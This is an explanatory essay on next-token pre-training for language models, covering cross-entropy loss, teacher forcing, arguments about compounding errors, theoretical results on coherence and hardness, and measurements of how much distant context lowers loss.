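# Next-token pre-training and long-range dependencies: the argument, the evidence and the alternative objectives

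## What does next-token pre-training optimise, and which tasks are thought to strain it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, or token. Developers build it in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the network works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at every point adjusts its internal numbers to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This objective is called next-token prediction. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists three later stages: training on example instructions with their responses, training toward answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics.

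Next-token pre-training teaches a model to reason, plan and stay consistent only to the extent that doing so helps it predict the next token. Researchers disagree about how well a model can learn to do them this way.

### The loss, in numbers

The pieces are tokens, which in English are usually whole words, often with the space attached. In other languages they tend to be smaller, and the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three in the textbook's example. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

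At each position the model puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gave the right token probability 1 would have a loss of 0, and each halving of that probability adds about 0.69. For example, the phrase "So long and thanks for" continues "all the fish". Jurafsky and Martin's illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the". Suppose it then gives 0.90 to "fish".

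| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.821 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.261 |
| fish | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Total | | 1.188 |

The average is 0.396 nats per token, and pre-training lowers this average over trillions of tokens. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity, which here is about 1.49. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 1.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but the comparison is only fair between models that tokenise text the same way.

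Only the probability of the true token enters the sum. It makes no difference how the model divided the other 0.56 at the first step, or whether one of the wrong candidates would have led to a good sentence.

### From the next token to the whole document

This looks like a very local way to grade a writer. The standard reply is the chain rule of probability, an identity that holds for any sequence whatever:

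P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the sum of the next-token losses. In the example, the model gives the whole continuation "all the fish" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 = 0.305, and −ln 0.305 is 1.188, the total at the foot of the table. So lowering the summed next-token loss on a document raises the log-probability the model gives the whole document by the same amount. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, state that minimising next-token loss and maximising document probability are equivalent if one ignores computation.

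The loss is at its minimum only when the model's probabilities match those of the source of the text, including every dependency between page 1 and page 300. In that sense the objective already covers long-range structure. But this doesn't guarantee that a network of limited size can represent those probabilities, or that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that lowers the loss) will find them. It also doesn't determine how much any one dependency affects the loss. Suppose a single token in a 1,000-token document depends on a fact from the opening paragraph. A model that tracks the fact gives that token a probability of 0.9, and an otherwise identical model that ignores it gives 0.1. Tracking the fact lowers the average loss by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002 nats per token.

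### Training with the right answers, writing without them

Around 1950, Claude Shannon devised a guessing game that resembles pre-training. One player guesses a hidden text letter by letter. After each wrong guess, the other player reveals the correct letter, and the guesser continues from the correct text. Similarly, if a model in pre-training favours "the" after "So long and thanks for" but the text has "all", its next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". Training a model this way, always from the true earlier tokens and never from its own guesses, is called teacher forcing.

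When people use the model, it generates text autoregressively: it picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one from the result, including any uncorrected mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that much criticism of next-token prediction confuses training with generation, and they are right that the distinction changes what the criticism amounts to.

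A common criticism of token-by-token generation is that errors accumulate. If only one answer is correct and the model errs at each token with probability ε, the probability of generating L tokens without a mistake is (1 − ε)^L. At a 1% error rate and 200 tokens, that is about 13%. The calculation is too pessimistic for ordinary prose, which has many acceptable continuations, and it ignores a model's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that it concerns only the execution of a plan. It assumes an accurate next-token predictor, and given one, an outer procedure that checks the output and backtracks might still recover the right answer. They worry that on certain tasks teacher forcing never produces an accurate predictor, because the revealed part of the answer makes a shortcut available. They demonstrate this on a small puzzle about choosing the one path that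 leads to a goal.

The most likely next token does not always begin the most likely sequence. Suppose a model gives "A" probability 0.6 and "B" 0.4, with two equally likely continuations after "A" and a single certain one after "B". Always taking the top token leads to "A" and a sequence of probability 0.3, while the sequence through "B" has probability 0.4. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in their survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, credit Bachmann and Nagarajan with showing that the chain rule "can break down" for this reason. But the chain rule still holds, and we use it to calculate these probabilities. The problem comes from always taking the top token. A model with the correct probabilities that samples its tokens from them reproduces the source distribution exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the chain rule but deny that it determines what a model will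 learn in training.

### How a position draws on earlier ones

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the vector at one position takes in a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, so information never flows from later positions to earlier ones. The model computes the weights, which add up to one, by comparing a learned query vector for the current position with a learned key vector for each position in the sum.

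Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the next words are "was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken; if they are "was too wide", it refers to the road. The text up to "it" doesn't settle which, so a useful vector at that position contains information about both nouns. Later positions can use what earlier positions have computed, which may be much more than the words themselves.

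Each loss term scores the prediction of one token, but its gradient flows back through attention to every earlier position that contributed. Training can therefore reinforce a computation at position 10 because it improves the prediction at position 50.

### Four kinds of demanding task

Critics of the objective have several different abilities in mind, and it rewards them in different ways.

Recall from far back in a text is the simplest of these tasks. For example, a contract names the supplier on page 2, and a clause on page 90 needs the name again. The loss on that name falls as soon as the model learns to retrieve it, so the objective rewards the skill directly, and models have become good at it. Wyatt and colleagues cite a 2024 score above 99% for Google's Gemini 1.5 on tests that hide one fact in a long text. They contrast this with the weaker performance of models from the same period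 at writing coherent summaries of long documents, which requires global integration, or combining many scattered parts into a consistent whole.

A chain of reasoning steps may require a lot of computation even when the relevant tokens are close together. The textbook has a problem that asks how many slices someone eats if they finish two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8. The answer takes two multiplications and an addition (2 × 16 = 32, 2 × 8 = 16, 32 + 16 = 48). If the training text includes the working, each number depends on one easy operation on nearby numbers. If it gives only "48", the model has to do all three operations before it produces a single token, which is why a written chain of thought helps so much.

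A lookahead task requires the model to work out a later token before it can write an earlier one correctly. Adding from left to right is an example. 347 + 251 is 598, but 347 + 261 is 608, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from later digits. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) use addition to separate what the loss rewards at a position, which is the current token, from what the task requires there. They trained small transformers on three-digit sums with one token per digit of the answer, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the later digits from the model's internal vectors just before it began to answer. When the digits were in reverse order, so that each carry came before the model needed it, the classifier identified the second digit 11% of the time, which is about chance. This rose to 29%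 with the digits in normal order, and to 69% in a variant that took in each number to be added as a single token.

So the models did look ahead when the current digit depended on it, but only partly. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model is under no direct pressure to work out more than the current token. That is a little strong for transformers in general, because corrections also flow back from later positions during training, but their models made almost no visible use of those corrections in the reversed sums. Bachmann and Nagarajan give an example from fiction, which they concede is hard to test. A novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, so its author has to settle the backstory first. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels would introduce conflicts and backstories arbitrarily and then contrive resolutions to fit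 them.

Sudoku is an example of global constraints, where many parts have to fit together at once. A digit in the first empty cell is right only if the rest of the grid can still be completed. When the grid is written out row by row under teacher forcing, later digits get easier to predict, because the ninth digit of a row follows from the other eight by elimination. A model may therefore reach a fairly low average loss by predicting the late cells well while guessing the early ones, even though a single wrong guess makes the whole solution wrong.

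Tasks like this are usually much easier to check than to do. Cao and Vempala give the example of texts of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are …". A program can produce any number of these texts by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that receives the product first has to factor it, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a feasible way to do that on an ordinary computer. No choice of training objective removes that obstacle. Failure on a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve is therefore weak evidence against next-token prediction until someone shows that the same network can learn the puzzle in another way.

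### The dispute

Critics argue that the objective gives only weak pressure toward the more demanding of these abilities. *LightMTP* (2026), which proposes an additional training target, says that the explicit signal covers only the next token and that a model learns about more distant ones "only insofar as it helps predict the next one", which can favour local patterns over longer structure. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) make similar criticisms, while Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, say only that teacher forcing "may not be optimal" for long-horizon reasoning and planning. Several of these papers propose their own alternatives, and three of the four base their claims about shortcuts or failed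 planning on the same 2024 experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Defenders answer that the objective already rewards long-range structure because it is the whole-document objective in another form, and Cao and Vempala prove a version of this for one family of networks, taking limits on computation into account. Defenders can also point to what the objective has achieved. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) grants that the loss looks limited at first glance, but credits it with broad linguistic, factual and reasoning abilities and tries to explain why it works so well. A third group thinks the argument about pre-training matters less than it seems, because later training supplies what is missing. Rewards for a correct final answer grade the whole solution at once, and a model that is allowed to write out intermediate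 results no longer has to settle everything before its first token. Baeumel and colleagues, whose experiments include neither, accept that either one changes what a model has to work out at each step. This third view is compatible with the critics being right about pre-training itself.

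## Can next-token prediction capture long-range structure in principle?

In principle it can, because any probability distribution over texts can be written exactly as a product of next-token probabilities, by the chain rule. But this shows only that a suitable predictor exists as a mathematical function. That function could be a lookup table with one entry for every possible text, which would need about 10^47 entries for texts of just ten tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. The chain rule doesn't show that a network of practical size can compute such a function or that training will find it.

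### Do errors accumulate?

The best-known objection is that small mistakes accumulate. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this case in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that each new token carries some risk of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of still being inside shrinks exponentially with length. If each token has an error rate of e, the chance that L tokens contain no mistakes is (1 − e)^L, as in the previous section. When e is 1%, a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of at least one mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life, with the chance of a perfect text halving about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun still held this view in September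 2025, when his slides for a New York University seminar described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun himself describes the independence of errors as "a very strong assumption". Miranda lists two more: that the error rate is the same at every position, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Strictly, exponential decay doesn't need independence. The probability that a whole text is right always equals

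(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_L)

where e₃, for example, is the chance of a mistake at the third token given that the first two were right. This is the chain rule again. The product decays exponentially if these rates stay above some fixed floor, however the errors are related. So the argument depends on whether the error rate stays up as a correct text grows longer, and on whether one wrong token should count as failure.

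Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the steady error rate. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, the "key" ones, really depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier to predict as context builds up. With k key tokens in a text of n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

with e_non close to zero. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, the chance of a correct text falls as a power of its length, and if k stops growing, the chance levels off. But concentrating the errors in a few tokens achieves nothing by itself. Take 200 tokens with an average error rate of 1%, and put all the errors on 18 key tokens. Each then has an error rate of about 11%, and the chance of a perfect text is 0.89^18, or about 12%, slightly worse than before. The improvement comes entirely from k growing more slowly than n, which Arbuzov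 and colleagues hypothesise and have not measured. They also predict that the share of key tokens is "small and stable", and a stable share would make k grow in proportion to n, which brings back exponential decay. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

The assumption that mistakes are permanent is weaker. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defence of it by a commenter called Razied, who argues that a model learns from text people wrote but, when generating, has to continue text it partly wrote itself. If it writes during a chess commentary that the queen was captured when it wasn't, it continues as if the capture had happened, and its next moves drift further from anything in the training data. The writer Gwern replied that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct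 it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. This refutes the claim that errors can only grow, but it doesn't show how often models recover.

Miranda suggests a simple model of recovery with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a language model goes off track with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%. The share of time it spends on track then settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%. If it can never return, that share falls towards zero as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes testing which version better fits the success rates of real systems with a verifier, a program that checks each step.

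In an intermediate case, a text can tolerate some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives each text an error budget, and the text stays acceptable until its accumulated error exceeds that budget. An error counts only if it commits the model to a meaning from which it can't recover the intended one. The probability of staying within budget still decays with length, and earlier errors speed up the decay because they leave less budget for the rest of the text. Verifiers help to the extent that they can check the constraints on a step locally, using the earlier tokens it depends on.

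A puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi gives a measure of how much checking can achieve. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed it without a mistake. Each call to a language model handled a single move and received only the information needed for it. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the winner is right with probability

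1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 without voting, the chance of making about a million correct moves in a row is about 10^−4577. According to the formula, sampling each move until one answer leads by three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. This works only if the right move is the most common answer and the samples don't all make the same mistake. The result supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's point that error accumulation is a failure to execute a plan, which an outer procedure can repair. It doesn't show whether the model can find the plan, because Meyerson and colleagues take the division into steps as given.

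### Error accumulation depends on the model's limits

LeCun's formula treats the error rate per token as fixed while the text gets longer. But the training loss covers whole texts, so training on longer texts can lower that rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves this for behaviour cloning, which is learning to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the expert is the writer of the text.

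Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for language models. Suppose that training selects the best-scoring model from a finite set of M candidates, using N independent texts, and that one of the candidates is the true source of the texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / N

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the distribution of generated texts is from that of real ones. For any way of scoring texts between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the source's by at most D. For example, a network whose settings fill a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible versions. After training on 100 million texts, its shortfall is at most about 0.12, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

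This guarantee requires the true source to be among the candidates, and no network exactly matches the source of all the text on the web. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the best candidate has a squared distance of at most ε² from the source, but next-token prediction picks one whose squared distance grows roughly as ε² times the length of the text, until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token will sometimes amplify error in proportion to length.

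A known statistical method can avoid this penalty using only the training data, but it's impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for one simple family of models no efficient algorithm can stop the penalty from growing substantially with length. If there are only two possible tokens, efficient algorithms can still reduce the penalty by any chosen constant factor.

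This is a better basis for the objection than a fixed error rate, because the error growth follows from the limits of the model. It also makes the objection less absolute, because a network that represents the source more closely has a smaller ε, and worst-case results like these don't show how fast errors grow in any particular language model.

### Why minimising next-token loss can yield coherent passages

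Cao and Vempala prove that a recurrent neural network (RNN) of suitable size with the lowest possible next-token loss cannot write passages that are recognisably wrong. An RNN reads a text in order and carries everything it needs forward in a fixed number of internal values, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions.

Their proof uses a kind of test called a distinguisher. It receives the text of a real document up to some point, followed by k tokens that are either the real continuation or one the model generated from the same text, and it outputs 0 or 1. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over all positions in all documents. For example, a test that flags arithmetic mistakes might flag 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.10. Such tests can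 be much simpler than the task they check.

Any test with an advantage provides a recipe for lowering the loss. Call the advantage α. Take the model's probability for each possible k-token continuation, multiply it by e^−α if the test flags the continuation, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. With the numbers above, the probabilities change like this:

| Continuation | Share of model's output | Share of real text | Probability multiplied by | Change in log-probability |
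|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12% | 2% | 0.915 | −0.0885 |
| Not flagged | 88% | 98% | 1.012 | +0.0115 |

Real text is mostly in the second row, so its average log-probability rises by 0.02 × (−0.0885) + 0.98 × 0.0115, or about 0.0095 nats per continuation, and the loss falls by the same amount. Windows that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so Cao and Vempala can't adjust them all at once. They sort the windows into k groups so that no two windows in a group overlap, and adjust the group where the test does best. They prove that the loss falls by at least α²/4k per token, which is 0.000125 nats for α = 0.1 and k = 20. The adjusted model is still a next-token predictor. To find the probability of a token, it adds up the adjusted probabilities of the k-token continuations consistent with it.

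An RNN can carry out this adjustment if it is somewhat larger than the original, with room for the test and some working space. Suppose training finds the lowest-loss network of a given size, but some test still has an advantage above ε against it. Then a slightly larger network could lower the loss by more than ε²/4k, even if nobody has found the test or knows what it checks. So if moving to the larger size lowers the loss by less than that, no such test exists.

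The last step is to choose the network's size. The loss starts at no more than ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens and can't fall below zero, so it can drop by ε²/(4k) or more at most 4k ln V / ε² times. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 37,000 drops. Cao and Vempala choose a size at random from a range ten times as long as this bound, so at least 90% of the choices aren't followed by a large drop, and training two networks of neighbouring sizes is enough with at least that probability.

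The resulting model passes every test that a small enough RNN can run on a window of k tokens, to within ε. Its size is at most on the order of

(k² / ε⁴) · (ℓ + k)

where ℓ is the largest permitted size of a test. The length of the document doesn't appear. Windows twice as long need a network four to eight times as large, and halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Cao and Vempala also bound the number of bits for each internal number, so the network can't hide its work in extremely long numbers.

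### How far the theorem reaches

Running time is the most serious limit. The bound on the number of steps is the test's running time multiplied by (k·2^k) raised to a power on the order of k/ε². For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, taking the unspecified constant as 1, the multiplier has more than 14,000 digits. It is this large because the adjustment step goes through every possible k-token continuation, and the proof may repeat that step many times. Deployed language models do a fixed and fairly modest amount of computation for each token. The theorem therefore explains why low loss and coherent passages go together when computing time is almost unlimited, but leaves open how much of the connection holds with a realistic amount of computation.

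The argument also assumes that training reaches the true minimum. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do so, and next-token training may settle on a shortcut, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. Cao and Vempala analyze the average loss over the whole distribution of texts and leave open how much training data a real learner would need. They prove their result for RNNs, not transformers.

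The definition of advantage also limits what the result shows. The text before each window is real, so the test can detect a continuation that contradicts something 300 pages earlier, but it doesn't cover what happens after the model has written thousands of tokens of its own. Cao and Vempala say that their result addresses accumulated error, but it does so only within k tokens. The advantage is also an average over positions. A mistake at one decisive point in a 1,000-token document falls within at most k of the overlapping windows, so with k = 20 it can add at most 20/1,000, or 0.02, to the advantage. A model could get that point wrong every time and still pass at ε = 0.1.

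A simpler inequality in the same paper applies to any language model, including a transformer. If a model's loss is δ nats per token above the lowest possible value, no test on k tokens has an advantage greater than √(kδ/2). For δ = 0.0001 and k = 200, this limit is 0.1. For δ = 0.01 and the same k, it is 1, which is the largest advantage any test can have, so the inequality rules out nothing. A very small excess loss therefore guarantees good passages of moderate length, but the guarantee weakens as the passages get longer.

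### Texts that are easy to write and hard to predict

Some texts, such as the prime-factor texts in the previous section, cannot be predicted well from left to right, however good the training is. The program that writes "The prime factors of 2491 are 47 × 53" starts from 47 and 53, but a next-token predictor receives the product first and has to factor it.

The opposite order, "47 × 53 = 2491", causes no trouble, because the predictor only has to multiply. Under the usual assumption that factoring is hard, Cao and Vempala prove that when the product comes first and the numbers are long enough, the output of any efficient next-token predictor differs almost completely from the real documents, with a statistical distance of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program that picks the primes first reproduces the distribution of real documents exactly.

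The loss on such a document is very uneven. If the two primes have 100 digits each, a model that can't factor their product has a loss of more than 200 nats on the first prime. Its loss on the second is close to zero, because it can divide the product by the first.

This doesn't contradict their main theorem. A small network can check a factorisation, so a loss-minimising model that passes every small test must be able to factor. The theorem guarantees this only because it allows the model an enormous running time.

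Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had already proved a more general version. Each text in their proof is a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. For example, "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" could be followed by 1101, which makes A, B and D true and C false. Such a text is quick to check, but predicting the first value after the formula can be very hard, because it requires working out whether any solution begins with that value.

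To see why, take any formula F and write a new one, "not A, or F", where A is a new variable that comes first. The new formula always has a solution, since A can be false. It has a solution in which A is true exactly when F has a solution. A model that gives the right probability to "true" as the first value would therefore determine whether F has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method solves every case.

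Lin and colleagues conclude that no ordinary autoregressive model can represent these texts at every length unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length. More training data doesn't help, and neither does approximation, because even predicting the probabilities to within a constant factor would solve the problem. Such a model also can't reliably rank finished answers. If it gives every string some probability, as language models usually do, it will sometimes rank an invalid text at least as high as a valid one.

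They compare four kinds of model, each of which gives up something different:

| Kind of model | Manageable size | Quick to score a text | Quick to generate a text | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some sets of texts that are easy to check, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | Every set of texts that is easy to check |
| Autoregressive with hidden symbols | Yes | No | Yes | Also sets where checking needs a hint, such as a solution |
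| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Anything |

An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. This avoids the hard next-token calculation but makes generation difficult. Lin and colleagues found that energy-based models trained from scratch predicted held-out text worse than ordinary autoregressive models. Multiplying a trained autoregressive model's probabilities by a learned correction improved prediction slightly for both network types on all three collections of text they tried.

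Hidden symbols solve the factoring example when the model writes the whole document, because it can first write "47, 53" as hidden symbols and then produce the visible sentence from left to right. The order matters, since Lin and colleagues prove that hidden symbols after the visible text add no power. If a user supplies 2491 and asks for its factors, the model still has to factor the number, however it was trained. The limit specific to next-token prediction is narrower and concerns texts whose writers worked things out in a different order from the one in which they wrote them down, as when someone sets a puzzle by starting from its solution.

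These proofs concern what happens as problems grow without limit, and they don't rule out a large enough model handling every case up to a given length. The practical concern is how much computation a model can do before each token. LeCun pointed out in the same interview that this amount is constant, whether the question is trivial or impossible. This is a better argument than the error formula. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation before it has to answer.

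## How much of the training signal comes from distant text?

By most measurements, only a small part of the training signal comes from distant text. Pre-training averages the loss over every token, and nearby text is enough to predict most tokens about as well as a model ever will. An ability that matters for only a few tokens therefore barely changes the average loss. Critics of next-token prediction see this as a reason why models learn long-range dependencies poorly, which is the dilution argument.

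Distant dependencies may be more common than the single distant fact in a 1,000-token document, but the same arithmetic applies. If, for example, distant text made one token in every 200 easier to predict by 2 nats, the average loss would still fall by only 2/200, or 0.01 nats. Slightly better predictions of common words could lower the loss by the same amount.

A model can still learn to use distant text when doing so reduces the loss only slightly. Under cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.90 at p = 0.10, so tokens the model already predicts well mostly stop affecting training. Many of the remaining tokens are hard to predict from any context. Their gradients are large but differ from text to text and partly cancel, while the gradient toward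 using distant text stays consistent. By this reasoning, the small share of the signal that comes from distant text should make learning to use it slow and noisy but not prevent it.

The effect is worse in one artificial case. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must copy out a string of 0s and 1s. It proves that if a transformer of a common design copies some very long string confidently, there is another string that it copies wrongly while adding almost nothing to the average loss. The experiments compare a run of zeros with the same run ending in a 1. The model's outputs for the two become nearly identical as the strings grow, so it writes a 0 where the 1 belongs. In a string of 1,000 digits, giving that 1 a probability of 0.001 adds only 6.9/1,000, or 0.007 nats, to the average loss. If the loss on the first string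 approaches zero, the gradient on the miscopied one does too, and training stops correcting the mistake. The transformer is partly responsible for the mistake, because it produces such similar outputs for the two strings.

### How much longer contexts help

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured how well four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, predict real text from contexts of different lengths. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,100 tokens, with no sign of a plateau, but on poetry it seemed to level off.

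They plot these gains but don't tabulate them. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, read the points off the published curves and fitted a formula in which the loss falls toward a floor as context grows. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the fitted floor on web pages is 0.72 bits per character, and each tenfold increase in context removes about three-quarters of the remaining distance to it. By this fit, going from 1,000 to 10,000 characters lowers the loss by very roughly 0.03 to 0.05 bits per character, or 0.1 to 0.16 nats per token. The readings are uncertain by about 0.02 bits. The floor is even less certain, because two of the four models kept improving at the longest contexts, where the formula flattens out.

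For longer ranges there are exact figures. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, ran three models on six books and repeatedly doubled the context. They label their results "perplexity", but the formula they give is the average loss. These are the results for Yi-6B-200K, a model that accepts up to 200,000 tokens:

| Context, in tokens | Fall in average loss, in nats | Tokens predicted better | Tokens predicted worse |
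|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.027 | 52.6% | 43.7% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.023 | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.018 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 0.013 | 45.8% | 39.8% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.009 | 39.8% | 35.4% |

Altogether, the extra 62,000 tokens lowered Yi's loss from 2.105 to 2.015 nats, or about 4%. The other two models' losses fell by 0.085 and 0.108 nats. The gain from distant text is several times larger than in the invented example, but it is spread over a very long range, and each doubling of the context adds less than the one before.

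Models seem to learn to use distant text late in training. Scheibner and colleagues trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it at regular intervals. Its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. The dilution argument predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if long-range structure were harder to learn. In either case, the model did learn to use long contexts through ordinary next-token training.

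A lower loss doesn't show that a model is following a plot or an argument over thousands of words. Scheibner and colleagues point out that each text may have a hidden property, such as its topic, that influences all its words. The more text a model sees, the more precisely it can estimate that property. De Giuli's formula similarly assumes that each document has its own version of the grammar, which the context gradually reveals. On either account, a model could use 10,000 characters of context to lower its loss without connecting any particular sentence to any other.

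### A few tokens or most of them?

The same average gain can be spread across tokens in very different ways. A fall of 0.027 nats in average loss could mean that every token became slightly easier to predict, or that the loss fell by 2 nats on one token in 74 and stayed the same on the rest.

Early evidence favoured the second pattern. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, then one of the best models for long texts, on books published before 1919. The model accepted 8,000 tokens of context, but its overall perplexity stopped improving beyond 2,000. Replacing or shuffling up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens made no notable difference overall.

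Distant text did help the model predict words whose last appearance was more than 2,000 tokens back, and complete rare words after their first piece. In one novel, the model had learned to count chapters. When the experimenters changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the next heading, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10. Most of the benefit came from fiction and other continuous books. The model's design may explain part of this result, because only the top two of its 22 layers could select distant text by its content. The others looked at nearby text.

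Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their newer models. In 14 of their 15 comparisons, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the context doubled, and they infer that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text. The last column of the table weakens that inference. Any change to the context will nudge almost every probability up or down, and nearly as many tokens became harder to predict as became easier, with a margin of only 3 to 10 percentage points across the three models. The tokens that gained most were nouns, adjectives and the first pieces of words, and the gains were larger when the added text repeated the five-token phrase that the model was completing. This looks much like the copying that Sun and colleagues found.

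Longer context seems to reduce a model's uncertainty in two ways. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grew, OLMo became almost certain of a growing minority of tokens on web pages, while its uncertainty about the rest slowly declined. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

### Finding the key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, developed a way to pick out the tokens that depend on distant text. A strong model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the last few thousand tokens. The long-short difference is

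LSD = ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | recent context only)

The paper's example is a story that opens with "Sarah has a dog named Buddy" and much later has "Sarah feels happy to play with Buddy". If the model gives the final "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 with the opening and 0.1 without it, the log-probabilities differ by ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A token counts as key if this difference is above 2 and the model gives it a probability of at least about 0.14 with the full context. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context.

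They checked the method on LongEval, a test in which the model must give the number stored on a named line of a long list, so the tokens that depend on the distant text are known in advance. Together, the two conditions separated those tokens from the rest of the answer with 98.2% accuracy. Fewer than 10% of tokens in a collection of government reports had a difference above 2.

They then tested how well perplexity on government reports predicted nine models' scores on three sets of long-context tests. A good predictor would have a correlation near −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

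| Predictor | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

LongBench consists mainly of question-answering and summarization tasks based on real documents, and RULER is a set of artificial tasks in which a model must find, trace or count items. Ordinary perplexity barely predicted models' scores on these benchmarks. Perplexity on the key tokens predicted them very well when a stronger model chose those tokens, but not when each model chose its own.

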